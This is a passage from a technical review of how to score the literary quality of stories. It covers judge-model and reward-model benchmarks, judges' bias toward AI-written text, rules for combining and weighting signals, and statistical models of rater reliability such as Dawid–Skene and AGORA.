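For example, if the last round added 0.01 and a fifth of its proposals were new, all further searching should add about 0.0025. Spangher and colleagues checked this by cutting earlier searches short at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the bound every time. But the estimate covers only criteria that this kind of search could find.

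They also considered whether the criteria were badly worded or the judge model too weak. They estimated that the best possible judge would raise the criteria model's AUC by at most 0.031 on any task. An increase of that size would close about half of the corrected gap of 0.06 on stories. Other ways of combining the criteria made no difference, and using separate criteria models for different kinds of story left the uncorrected gap at about 0.125.

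Two people then read 50 texts per task that the full-text model had rated much more highly than the criteria model. Many of these texts were clearly written, contained a twist or did something new. The readers could name these qualities, so they were not strictly tacit. A judge model might have learned that twists are good and still be unable to distinguish a good one from a bad one. Novelty raises a different problem, because a judge model given one story has no information about how often the same idea appeared on the forum that year. The full-text model trained on thousands of the forum's stories and could have learned which ideas were common, so some of the gap may come from missing context.

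The method is also limited because no literary expert wrote a rubric for the study, and each full-text model comes from a single training run. Except in peer review, the data doesn't record individual judgments, so it can't be used to separate readers' shared tastes from their differences in taste.

Whose choices the model learns from matters more to a builder than the cause of the gap. A model trained on r/WritingPrompts votes will reproduce that forum's taste, including its preference for twists. If the goal is to match the judgement of one magazine's editors, and only 200 of their decisions are available, a rubric written with those editors may well be a better choice than a trained model, despite what the rubric leaves out.

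### Judging texts that have no obvious faults

Many reward models do well on general tests, where the worse text often contains an error. *Beyond Correctness* tests them on texts without such errors. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from fiction and poetry to speeches and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of these for serious faults in grammar, fact or relevance.

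Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and publishable, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length. These rules excluded close calls, so a model that shared the annotators' taste should do well.

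Standard reward models, which score a text without explaining why, averaged 52.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Two of the four models have identical published results in seven of eight English genres, which looks like a copying error, so this average is approximate. The best reward model, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

The paper's own results give little support to its conclusion that judging writing may require explicit reasoning. The other two reasoning reward models scored only between 50.3% and 62.6%. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English as a judge. LitBench's reward models did worse when they reasoned first. Something about the winning model's training probably matters more, but the comparison doesn't isolate it.

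The matching for length was also loose. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. The two figures would have been close if the texts in each pair had been nearly equal in length.

Since language models wrote every text, the percentages probably don't apply to human stories. The annotators' guidelines describe formulaic writing partly through habits of AI text, such as starting every paragraph with a subheading or using "quantum" where it doesn't belong. A model could do well by spotting these habits, which few human stories share. But for human stories too, a reward model's skill at finding errors is probably poor evidence that it can recognise merit.

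### Giving newer judge models a rubric

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested newer models on 526 items from the same benchmark, with and without a rubric.

| Judge model | Without a rubric | With a rubric | Verdicts that changed with the order of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
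| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |

The rubric helped only GPT-5.2. The last column, which covers judgments without a rubric, suggests that showing the judge each pair in both orders and discarding the verdicts that change is an easy way to improve accuracy with some models. A judge that changes its verdict when the texts swap places is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on those pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was therefore right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, and GPT-5.2 on only about 55%.

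Scoring each part of merit separately can at least show which parts a judge model handles badly. In *CLIN*, seven models rated short Persian texts, many of them a single sentence. For human-written texts, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at an average of .40 for originality and .35 for elaboration, but only .20 for emotion and .07 for attractiveness. Showing the models examples of human ratings did not improve agreement.

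The wording of the question matters too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, every post-trained judge model failed a basic competence check when asked which story was "more creative", while their base versions passed. Some of the post-trained judges kept picking the same position when the texts were scrambled.

### Learning from editors' corrections

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on professional writers' edits, which show a preference without the editor having to explain it. They started with 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each scored from 1 to 10 before and after editing, and treated the edited version as the better one. They trained on 1,000 of these pairs and tested the models on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets.

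| Model | Human against AI passages | Pairs of human passages | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Writing Quality Reward Model | 99.8% | 67.3% | 74.3% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0% | 47.3% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 40.9% |

The trained model has the best overall score by about nine points, but its lead comes largely from distinguishing human writing from AI writing, which Pangram does equally well without being trained to judge quality. On pairs of human passages, the trained model is no better than o1, o3 or GPT-4o with a few examples. Only the column for those pairs matters to someone whose stories are all human-written. That column is based on 300 comparisons, so differences of a point or two are too small to be meaningful.

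Chakrabarty and colleagues also had nine professional writers rank AI-written drafts and edited versions. The writers' rankings matched the model's 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the model's scores differed by more than one point. For an individual writer, agreement rose from 55% when the scores were within half a point to 80% when they differed by more than three. If the same holds for human stories, a builder could trust large differences in the model's scores but should treat stories with nearly equal scores as tied.

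The results on human passages may make the general models look better than they are, because the dataset includes excerpts by award-winning authors that the models may have seen in training. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. It named the author or the work in six cases. It gave the four literary passages whose source it named an average of 9.5 out of 10, and the one whose source it didn't name an 8. This sample is far too small to prove that fame raises scores, but it does show that removing an author's name doesn't reliably hide who wrote a well-known passage.

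Moëll also found that the model's explanations were a poor guide to its scores. Its explanations included praise for vocabulary, but when he altered five famous passages, their scores fell by an average of only 0.4 points with simpler vocabulary, compared with 2.8 points with simpler structure. To find out which criteria a judge model actually uses, an editor would therefore do better to alter some stories and see how the scores change.

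### Models that prefer machine-written stories

*StoryAlign* tests models on picking the best of four stories, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest of the existing models, at 66.3%, and StoryReward, a reward model trained for the task, scored 75.0%. The existing models generally did worse when the right answer was a human story and the others were AI-written, and StoryReward largely corrected this.

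Its training data explains why, and also why it may be less useful for ranking human stories. Of about 100,000 pairs, some 30,000 set a human story against a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Another 10,000 compared two AI-written continuations, one of which was written with the human ending as a guide, and language models chose the winners in roughly 54,000 more. Only about 6,000 pairs compared two human stories, with readership as the label. Language models also did much of the first ranking for the test, before people checked it, so the test may favour judges with similar preferences.

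A rubric with many items doesn't prevent this preference. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* used 11 dimensions of creativity. The judge model rated human-written and AI-written stories significantly differently on all 11, while the human raters did so on only two.

More recent models show the same tendency, at least outside fiction. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred AI-written sections of academic papers to versions by human experts in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. Rubrics written by a language model produced the same preference. When the researchers adjusted the rubrics to fit a set of good human-written sections, the human versions scored higher than the AI ones, including on new papers. But a rubric adjusted to prefer human text may be detecting human authorship, as Pangram does, and the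 result doesn't show whether it can rank one human text above another.

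## Putting signals on one scale and adding them with fixed weights

Votes, editors' ratings and judge models' ratings give each story several numbers on unrelated scales. The simplest way to get one quality score is to convert the signals to a common scale and add them with weights chosen in advance. This needs no answer key or training, but the result can depend heavily on the choice of scale.

Take four new stories:

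| Story | Votes | Editor (1 to 5) | Judge model (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 120 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 15 | 3 | 5 |

Adding the raw numbers gives A 908 points, C 133, B 53 and D 23, so A wins even though the editor liked it least. The result is almost the same as ranking by votes, because the votes differ by hundreds and the ratings by only a few points.

### Standard scores, ranks and logarithms

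A standard score measures how far a value is from the average, in units of the signal's standard deviation (the square root of its variance):

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The votes have a mean of 268.75 and a standard deviation of 366.5, so A's 900 votes become 1.72 and B's 40 become −0.62. Converting the two ratings the same way gives all three signals equal spread, so they can be added.

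Ranks keep only the order. The best story on each signal gets 4 points and the worst gets 1.

| Story | Raw sum | Sum of standard scores | Sum of ranks | Standard scores, with votes as logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **908** | −0.25 | 7 | −0.46 |
| B | 53 | **1.35** | 9 | 1.44 |
| C | 133 | 1.31 | **10** | **1.90** |
| D | 23 | −2.40 | 4 | −2.89 |

Standard scores put B just ahead of C only because A's 900 votes inflate the standard deviation, which reduces C's lead of 80 votes over B to 0.22. If A had 400 votes, the same lead would be worth 0.52, and C would move ahead of B without any change to either.

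Taking logarithms of the votes first fixes most of this. A logarithm turns ratios into differences, so going from 40 votes to 120 counts as much as going from 300 to 900. C's lead in votes is then worth 0.72, and C comes first overall. The drawback is that going from 1 vote to 3 counts just as much, though the two extra votes may only have come from the writer's friends. Adding 1 to each count before taking the logarithm reduces this effect. It also allows stories with no votes to be scored, since zero has no logarithm.

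Standard scores discard the average level, so the best story in a poor collection can look as good as the best story in a good one. They also magnify a signal that barely varies. If a judge model gives nearly every story a 7, the few 8s will get very high standard scores, whether or not those stories are better. Ranks discard the average level too, along with the distances between scores. A's 780-vote lead over C and B's 25-vote lead over D each count as one rank.

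Another option is to map one signal onto another's distribution. Suppose the editor gives a 5 to the best 3% of stories and a 4 to the next 12%. The 3% of stories with the most votes then get a 5 for votes, the next 12% get a 4, and so on. This is ranking with more readable units, and it replaces the gaps between vote counts with the gaps between the editor's scores. It goes wrong if the two signals cover different stories. If the editor saw only a shortlist, for example, her top 3% is a much more select group than the top 3% by votes.

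The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of signal.

| Signal | Suitable scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, sales, links | Logarithm, then standard score | A few huge counts would otherwise dominate |
| Editors' ratings | Standard score within each editor's ratings | Removes leniency, if the editors got similar stories |
| Judge models' ratings | Average of several runs, then standard score | Single ratings fall on a few whole numbers, so ranks would have many ties |
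| Classifier probabilities | Ranks | Values near 0 and 1 often express unwarranted confidence |
| Scores from comparisons | Standard score | The distances already have a meaning |
| Perplexity | A cut-off at each end, outside the sum | Neither higher nor lower is consistently better |

Anyone who will score new stories later should save the mean and standard deviation from the first batch and reuse them. Otherwise a story's score will depend on which other stories are in its batch.

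### Adding, multiplying and filtering

Signals that share a scale can be combined by addition or by other rules. The next table applies five rules to the ranks of the four stories. For the two filter rules, a story passes a signal's filter if its rank on that signal is 3 or 4.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | What one wrong signal can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 9 | 10 | 4 | Shift the total a little |
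| Product | 8 | 24 | 36 | 2 | Veto, if it is close to zero |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Let a bad story in |
| Pass every filter | No | No | Yes | No | Veto |
| Pass any filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Let a bad story in |

The sum is the rule here least affected by an error in one signal. Suppose three classifiers each give a good story a probability of 0.8, and then one malfunctions and returns 0.05. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.55, while the product falls from 0.51 to 0.03. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) found in *On combining classifiers* that the sum outperformed the other rules they tested, which they explained by its lower sensitivity to errors in the individual estimates. Alkoot and Kittler report in *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors* that a weaker classifier hurt a majority vote but not the sum.

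Requiring a story to pass more filters keeps out more bad stories but also rejects more good ones. Suppose each of three filters wrongly rejects 10% of good stories and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring a story to pass all three rejects 27.1% of the good stories and accepts only 0.1% of the bad ones. Requiring it to pass at least one swaps those two error rates. Requiring it to pass at least two keeps both error rates at 2.8%, because one filter's mistake doesn't change the result when the other two are right.

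A veto is still the right rule for flaws that no amount of merit can offset. For example, a plagiarised story should be rejected even if readers loved it. The threshold for AI detectors is also this kind of veto.

### Filter rules on web text

The most direct comparison of filter rules is in Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*. They wanted to cut a web collection of 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion, using three tests:

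- **Classifier:** one or both of two fastText classifiers had to score the page highly. One was DCLM's, and they trained the other on textbook-like AI-written text and pages that a language model had rated as educational.
- **Readability:** the number of words plus the number of very short words, divided by the number of sentences, had to be low enough.
- **Tokens per character:** this ratio had to be within normal bounds, because extreme values often indicate junk.

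They set the classifier thresholds separately for each rule so that every rule kept at least 10 trillion tokens. They then trained three models per rule, each with 1.4 billion parameters and a different random sample of 35 billion tokens.

| Rule for keeping a page | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50.74 | 0.39 |
| Either classifier, and both other tests | 51.18 | 0.53 |
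| Any two of the three tests | 51.19 | 0.17 |
| Either classifier, or both other tests | 51.06 | 0.11 |
| Both classifiers, and at least one other test | 51.29 | 0.05 |
| Either classifier, and at least one other test | **51.66** | 0.19 |

Under the winning rule, the classifiers together can reject a page, but readability or the token ratio alone cannot. That makes sense if these two are cruder and more likely to reject a good page. But the first four rules are within 0.23 points of each other, less than some of them vary between runs, and the winner's lead is modest given that it was the best of five. With models of 7 billion parameters, filtering at all mattered much more than the exact rule. The winner scored 63.09, the rule requiring all three tests scored 62.65, and unfiltered text scored 61.05.

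Emami Gohari and colleagues also varied the readability and token thresholds by subject, making them more lenient for pages about science, education, technology and medicine, because good pages on these subjects are often hard to read. A literary collection might need the same leniency for poetry or dialect, where ordinary readability and grammar scores mean something different.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead used the maximum from three classifiers, two that imitated large models' ratings of educational value and the fastText classifier from DCLM. Each classifier ranked all the pages into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and each page got the highest of its three group numbers.

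They chose this rule because different classifiers select different pages. In one sample of the web, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers together rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but only 10.1% of these were selected by both. Keeping only the pages that both selected would have discarded about 90% of the total.

| Selection by | Share of text labelled high quality | Average score of an 8-billion-parameter model |
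|---|---|---|
| Three single classifiers in the ensemble | 9% to 14% | 58.0 to 58.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 8% | 59.0 |
| Maximum of the three | 25% | 59.4 |

Taking the maximum roughly doubled the amount of high-quality text without lowering the score. Part of the gain may come from quantity, since a larger set means fewer repeats during training. Su and colleagues tried only this way of combining classifiers, so their results don't show that the maximum is better than a sum.

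Taking the maximum of the signals suits a builder who needs a lot of text and whose signals measure different kinds of merit. It is riskier for a small fiction collection. It would let in a story that only the editor loved, but also one that a judge model overrated by accident, and such errors would become more common as signals were added.

### Dawes and equal weights

A sum also needs weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights are often just as good as weights that favor the better signals or are fitted to data. He called a model "proper" if its weights were chosen to give the best predictions, and "improper" if they came from anywhere else, including intuition and chance.

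His main example concerns psychology students at the University of Oregon. Teachers had rated 111 of them some years after admission, and the task was to predict these ratings from a test score, an undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the student's earlier college. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated with the teachers' at .19, though this figure is based on only 23 students. The predictions of a regression fitted to half the students and tested on the rest correlated at .38. An equally weighted sum of the three standardised numbers correlated at .48.

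Dawes collected five such comparisons. He and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study and fixed only the signs, so that each predictor counted in the right direction.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
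| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Teachers' later ratings | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Even random weights did at least as well as the judges. Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four studies that reported both, but two of those three used the same 90 students, so they are hardly separate evidence. Fitted weights did clearly better in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 861 cases for 11 predictors.

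The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same signals produce similar scores. If two signals X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80, even though each gives double weight to a different signal. If X and Y correlate at .50, the two sums correlate at .93. Fitted weights also reflect random error in the cases used to fit them, and with few cases this error reduces accuracy more than the better weights improve it.

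Dawes also gives a formula for how well an equal-weight sum predicts. If *m* standardised signals correlate with the criterion at *v* on average, and with each other at *r* on average, then

correlation of the sum with the criterion = m·v / √(m + m(m − 1)·r)

If three signals each correlate with expert judgement at .40, their sum correlates with it at .69 when the signals are uncorrelated, .55 when they correlate with each other at .30, and .43 when they correlate at .80. Adding a third judge model whose scores mostly duplicate those of the first two therefore helps very little.

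### What the human judges were good at

Dawes thought experts were good at choosing what to look for and coding it, but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

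This suggests asking an editor to rate plot, voice and dialogue separately and letting a formula combine the ratings. But Dawes's judges mostly saw the same numbers as the formula, whereas an editor reads the story, so her overall rating may reflect something that none of the separate ratings captures. The formula can easily include it as one more signal.

Equal weights can also settle an argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on those properties. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the two researchers made them equal, and all sides accepted the resulting choice. Editors who agree that plot and style both matter but disagree about how much could do the same. The Denver case shows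 that people can accept equal weights, but there was no outcome to check the weights against.

### When equal weights are safe

Dawes's result depends on four conditions, and signals of literary quality don't always meet them.

Before a signal is added to the sum, it must be known whether a higher value means better or worse writing. More praise from editors is presumably better, but nobody can say in advance whether longer sentences or rarer words are better. Signals like these should stay out of the sum until there is some evidence either way.

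The signals must be on a common scale. Dawes called equal weighting without standardisation "nonsensical", and story A's 908 points show why.

The signals should not be negatively related. If X and Y correlate at −.50, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at only .50, so the ranking depends much more on the weights. This can easily happen on a shortlist. If stories were shortlisted by their total score, one with few votes must have had a high rating from the editor, so votes and ratings will tend to be negatively related among the shortlisted stories even if they agreed in the full collection.

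Finally, there must be too little data to fit good weights. Dawes put the threshold at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. Someone with six signals and 50 expert ratings should therefore use equal weights, while someone with 2,000 expert ratings can probably do better by fitting. (The threshold is rough. The Oregon regression had about 18 students per predictor and still lost.)

Giving every signal equal weight can give different kinds of signal very unequal weights. With five judge models and one editor, the judge models get five-sixths of the total weight, which also applies to any biases they share. Averaging the judge models' scores first, then adding that average to the editor's rating, avoids this.

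### Aligning several raters of web text

In *FIRE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the four QuRating scores using a formula that deals with both scale and overlap. They did not think standardising the scores was enough, because the point at which a text becomes useful for training may differ between raters. The texts in one rater's top tenth might be excellent, while those in another's are only decent.

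They therefore sorted the texts by each rater's score, divided them into intervals and drew a sample from each interval. GPT-4o compared the sampled texts with randomly chosen ones and picked the more informative text each time. The share of comparisons that an interval's texts won became that interval's new score, and a smooth curve filled the gaps between intervals. A text in a rater's top interval gets a high score only if texts from that interval tend to win.

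The final score is a weighted sum. Each rater's weight is the win rate of its top interval, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the rater's scores correlate more with the other raters' scores.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of normalised scores | 47.1% |
| Random | 47.5% |
| Maximum of aligned scores | 47.9% |
| Best single rater (facts) | 48.1% |
| FIRE | 50.0% |

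These figures come from models with 1.3 billion parameters. When Xu and colleagues left out the alignment, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, to below that of the plain average. It fell by 2 points without the correction for overlap, and by only 0.2 without the win rates as weights. This last result fits Dawes's argument that precise weights matter little once the scales are right.

The plain average, however, did 0.4 points worse than random selection. This seems to be a failure of equal weights, possibly because the average pointed in the wrong direction, since selecting for writing style alone did no better than random selection on these tests. The difference may also be chance. Xu and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, and in GneissWeb, runs of similar models varied by about that much. FIRE's lead is large enough to take more seriously, but some of it may come from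 GPT-4o, whose comparisons are in effect a fifth signal that the plain average did not have.

### Subtracting a bad model

Weights can also be negative. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, trained two n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it and run cheaply on ordinary processors. The "good" model learned from academic papers and textbook-like text, and the "bad" one from tweets and spam. A useful page should have low perplexity under the good model and high perplexity under the bad one, so they standardised both and computed

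score = 0.7 · z_good − 0.3 · z_bad

where lower is better. They kept the best 30% or 60% of 211 million web pages and counted how many pages with a high educational rating survived. On average, the good model alone kept 81% of these pages and the pair kept 89%. The bad model alone kept only 52%, so a weak signal was a valuable addition because it caught what the good model missed, such as politely written advertising. Pairing the good model with one trained on Wikipedia, a signal of the same kind, lowered the figure to 76%.

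The weights matter more here than in Dawes's examples because the two signals are likely to be negatively correlated once both are scaled so that higher means better. Fluent, ordinary text is probably easy for both models to predict, which raises its score on one signal and lowers it on the other. Kim and colleagues chose the weight of 0.7 by trying several values on the same pages they used for the final test, so the 89% is slightly inflated. They did not train a model on the selected text. For fiction, the bad model would need different training data, because one trained on tweets may penalise a chatty narrator or realistic dialogue.

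### Letting the raters vote on pairs

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to record only which of two texts each rater scores higher. *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with four raters of web text, including the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. If three of the four score text A higher, the pair is assigned a 0.75 probability that A is better. *MuRating* used 300,000 pairs labeled this way to train a model that gives each text a single score, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as QuRating.

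On the four stories, this method gives the same order as adding ranks. C beats B on votes and on the judge model's rating, so it wins that pair two to one. Across all pairs and signals, C wins 7 comparisons, B 6, A 4 and D 1, which are their rank sums minus 3. The method therefore discards distances as ranks do, so a rater who barely prefers one text counts as much as a rater who strongly prefers the other.

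A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen this way averaged 51.2 on 12 English tests. With text chosen using a single rater, the average ranged from 47.8 for the weakest rater to 50.2 for the best, DCLM. The method weighted all raters equally, although some were evidently better than others.

Like averaging, voting can't correct a preference that most of the raters share. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours factual text and underrepresents stories and creative writing. In their multilingual experiment, the model trained on selected text scored 67.7 on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, while a model trained on randomly chosen text scored 69.3. The random set was 50% larger, which may explain some of the difference.

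## Weighting raters by reliability without an answer key

Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows which raters are better. But if several raters have judged the same stories, their ratings give some evidence of who is more reliable. A rater whose verdicts resemble nobody else's is probably careless or judging something different. Several statistical methods use agreement between raters to weight them without an answer key (a set of labels trusted as correct).

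### How agreement can reveal reliability

Suppose an editor, a teacher and a student each rate the same 1,000 stories. The editor's ratings correlate with the teacher's at .48 and with the student's at .40, while the teacher's and the student's correlate at .30. If two raters' ratings have nothing in common except the quality of the stories, the correlation between them is the product of each rater's own correlation with quality:

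correlation between raters i and j = rᵢ · rⱼ

The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, so we can solve for the editor's correlation with quality:

r_editor = √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.80

The same calculation gives .60 for the teacher and .50 for the student. We now know who is most reliable without knowing the quality of any story. Two raters would not be enough, because one correlation can't determine two unknowns. We also have to assume that the raters are better than chance, since three people who all preferred bad stories would produce the same correlations.

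The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know a story's quality, one rater's error doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose the teacher and the student both overrate long stories, and this raises the correlation between their ratings to .60. The formula now gives .57 for the editor, .85 for the teacher and .71 for the student, which moves the editor from first place to last even though her ratings haven't changed.

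Weighting raters by agreement favors a taste that most of them share, just as it favors a shared bias. The ten poets and 106 students in Kaufman and colleagues' study had sharply different tastes. If a builder pooled their ratings and weighted everyone by agreement, the poets would get low weights because there were fewer of them. A builder should therefore weight raters only within the group whose taste the score should measure.

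### Dawid–Skene, one round at a time

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Applied to stories that are either good or poor, their method has four steps:

1. Give each story an initial label. If two of three raters called it good, its probability of being good starts at 0.67.
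2. Build an error table for each rater, which records how often the rater says "good" about good stories and about poor ones. A story with a probability of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a good story and one-third of a poor one.
3. Use the tables to update every story's label, so that verdicts from more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this alternation the EM algorithm, short for expectation–maximisation. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", because each round's estimates make the observed ratings at least as probable as the previous round's did. It can still converge on estimates that are not the best overall.

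The update in step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. For a story's possible category *k*,

P(k | ratings) ∝ πₖ · θ₁(y₁ | k) · θ₂(y₂ | k) · …

Here πₖ is the estimated share of stories that belong to category *k*, and θⱼ(yⱼ | k) is the probability, from rater *j*'s table, that the rater gives a story in that category the rating yⱼ.

Suppose half of all stories are good. An editor who is right 90% of the time says a particular story is good, and two readers who are each right 60% of the time say it is poor.

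| Verdict | Probability if the story is good | Probability if the story is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Editor says good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First reader says poor | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second reader says poor | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three together | 0.144 | 0.036 |

The odds are 4 to 1 that the story is good, a probability of 80%, whereas a majority vote would have rated it poor. The editor's verdict multiplies the odds by 9 and each reader's divides them by 1.5, so outvoting her would take six such readers.

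In the next round, this story counts as 0.8 of a good one. That slightly raises the editor's estimated accuracy and lowers the readers', which gives her even more influence. This feedback is useful if she is more accurate, but if the raters with the early lead share a bias, it increases the influence of that bias.

Unlike a single accuracy figure, an error table can also correct for a rater's strictness. Suppose a strict editor calls 60% of good stories "good" but only 2% of poor ones. Her "good" multiplies the odds that a story is good by 30 (0.60 / 0.02), while her "poor" divides them by only 2.45 (0.98 / 0.40). A simple average would treat the two verdicts as equally informative.

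The method has the same ambiguity as the three correlations, because swapping "good" and "poor" throughout would fit the ratings equally well. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, in the manual for the statistics program Stan, suggests starting with a mild assumption that raters are probably better than chance. With two categories, this means expecting each rater to be right about 83% of the time before taking the ratings into account.

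### Difficult items and careless raters

Dawid–Skene gives each rater the same error rates on every story in a category. GLAD, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, also allows some items to be harder than others. The probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's skill and β is how easy the item is. On a very easy item almost everyone is right, and on a very hard one even experts are close to guessing. In one test, 20 crowd workers sorted 160 photographs into smiles of enjoyment and merely social smiles. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for a majority vote.

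This model suits fiction poorly in two ways. It would treat a story that half of all readers love and half hate as a hard item with a definite answer. It also allows a rater's α to be negative, in which case it reverses that rater's verdicts. This is right for someone who misread the instructions and swapped the labels. But if a critic reliably dislikes what most of the panel likes, each of her recommendations would count as evidence against the story she recommended.

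*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents MACE, a model that focuses on rater carelessness. It assumes that a rater either gives the correct label or picks one by personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. On three language tasks, the best version's estimates of each rater's trustworthiness correlated with the rater's actual accuracy at .90 or .91, compared with .73 to .81 for the rater's average agreement with the others. MACE also estimates how certain each label is. On one task, its accuracy rose from 93% to 96% when Hovy and colleagues kept only the 90% of items with the most certain labels.

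Hovy and colleagues also warn against deleting the raters who agree least with the others. Each deletion raises the measured agreement, so there is no natural place to stop before only one rater is left.

Careless raters are harder to find when the task is subjective. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods that detect them from their labels alone. Most methods were good at catching simulated raters who clicked at random. But most real spammers' labels were distributed much like those of conscientious raters, and the few spammers that the methods reliably caught tended to repeat one answer. For literary ratings, a low weight is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and a better test is to have the rater rate some stories twice.

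### Using the order of a rating scale

Raters usually score stories from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Dawid–Skene treats these scores as unordered categories, so a 4 is no closer to a 5 than to a 1. On a scale with *K* points, it estimates K(K − 1) probabilities per rater, which is 20 on a five-point scale. A rater who scores 50 stories therefore provides 2.5 ratings per probability.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, needs only *K* numbers per rater because the method uses the order of the scale. It borrows the graded-response model from educational testing. If a story's latent quality is θ, the probability that a judge gives it at least a *k* is

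P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ)

Here σ is the logistic function, α is the judge's reliability, and βₖ is a threshold for each rating above the lowest. A lenient judge has low thresholds. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

One judge might have α = 2 and a threshold of 2 for giving a 4, while another has α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2.

| Quality of the story | First judge gives at least a 4 | Second judge gives at least a 4 |
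|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 12% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |

A 4 is good evidence of quality if it comes from the first judge, but almost no evidence if it comes from the second. AGORA estimates α and the thresholds with an alternating procedure like Dawid–Skene's. Each judge's weight is roughly proportional to α², so the first judge would get about 100 times the weight of the second, before adjusting for how close each story is to the judge's thresholds. If the judges rate several aspects, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also estimates how these are related and uses ratings of one to improve the estimates of another.

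The graded-response model assumes that a judge's ratings tend to rise with quality across the whole scale, so it can't describe a reader who gives low marks to both the worst stories and the strangest of the best ones. Dawid–Skene can describe such a reader if there are enough ratings.

Estimated weights also contain errors, which matter more when there are few items. Ahn shows that with *N* items, the squared correlation between AGORA's score and true quality falls short of the best possible value by about κ/N, where κ depends on the judges. The plain mean falls short by a fixed amount Δ, however many items there are. AGORA therefore becomes the better choice above a break-even number of items:

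N_c = κ / Δ

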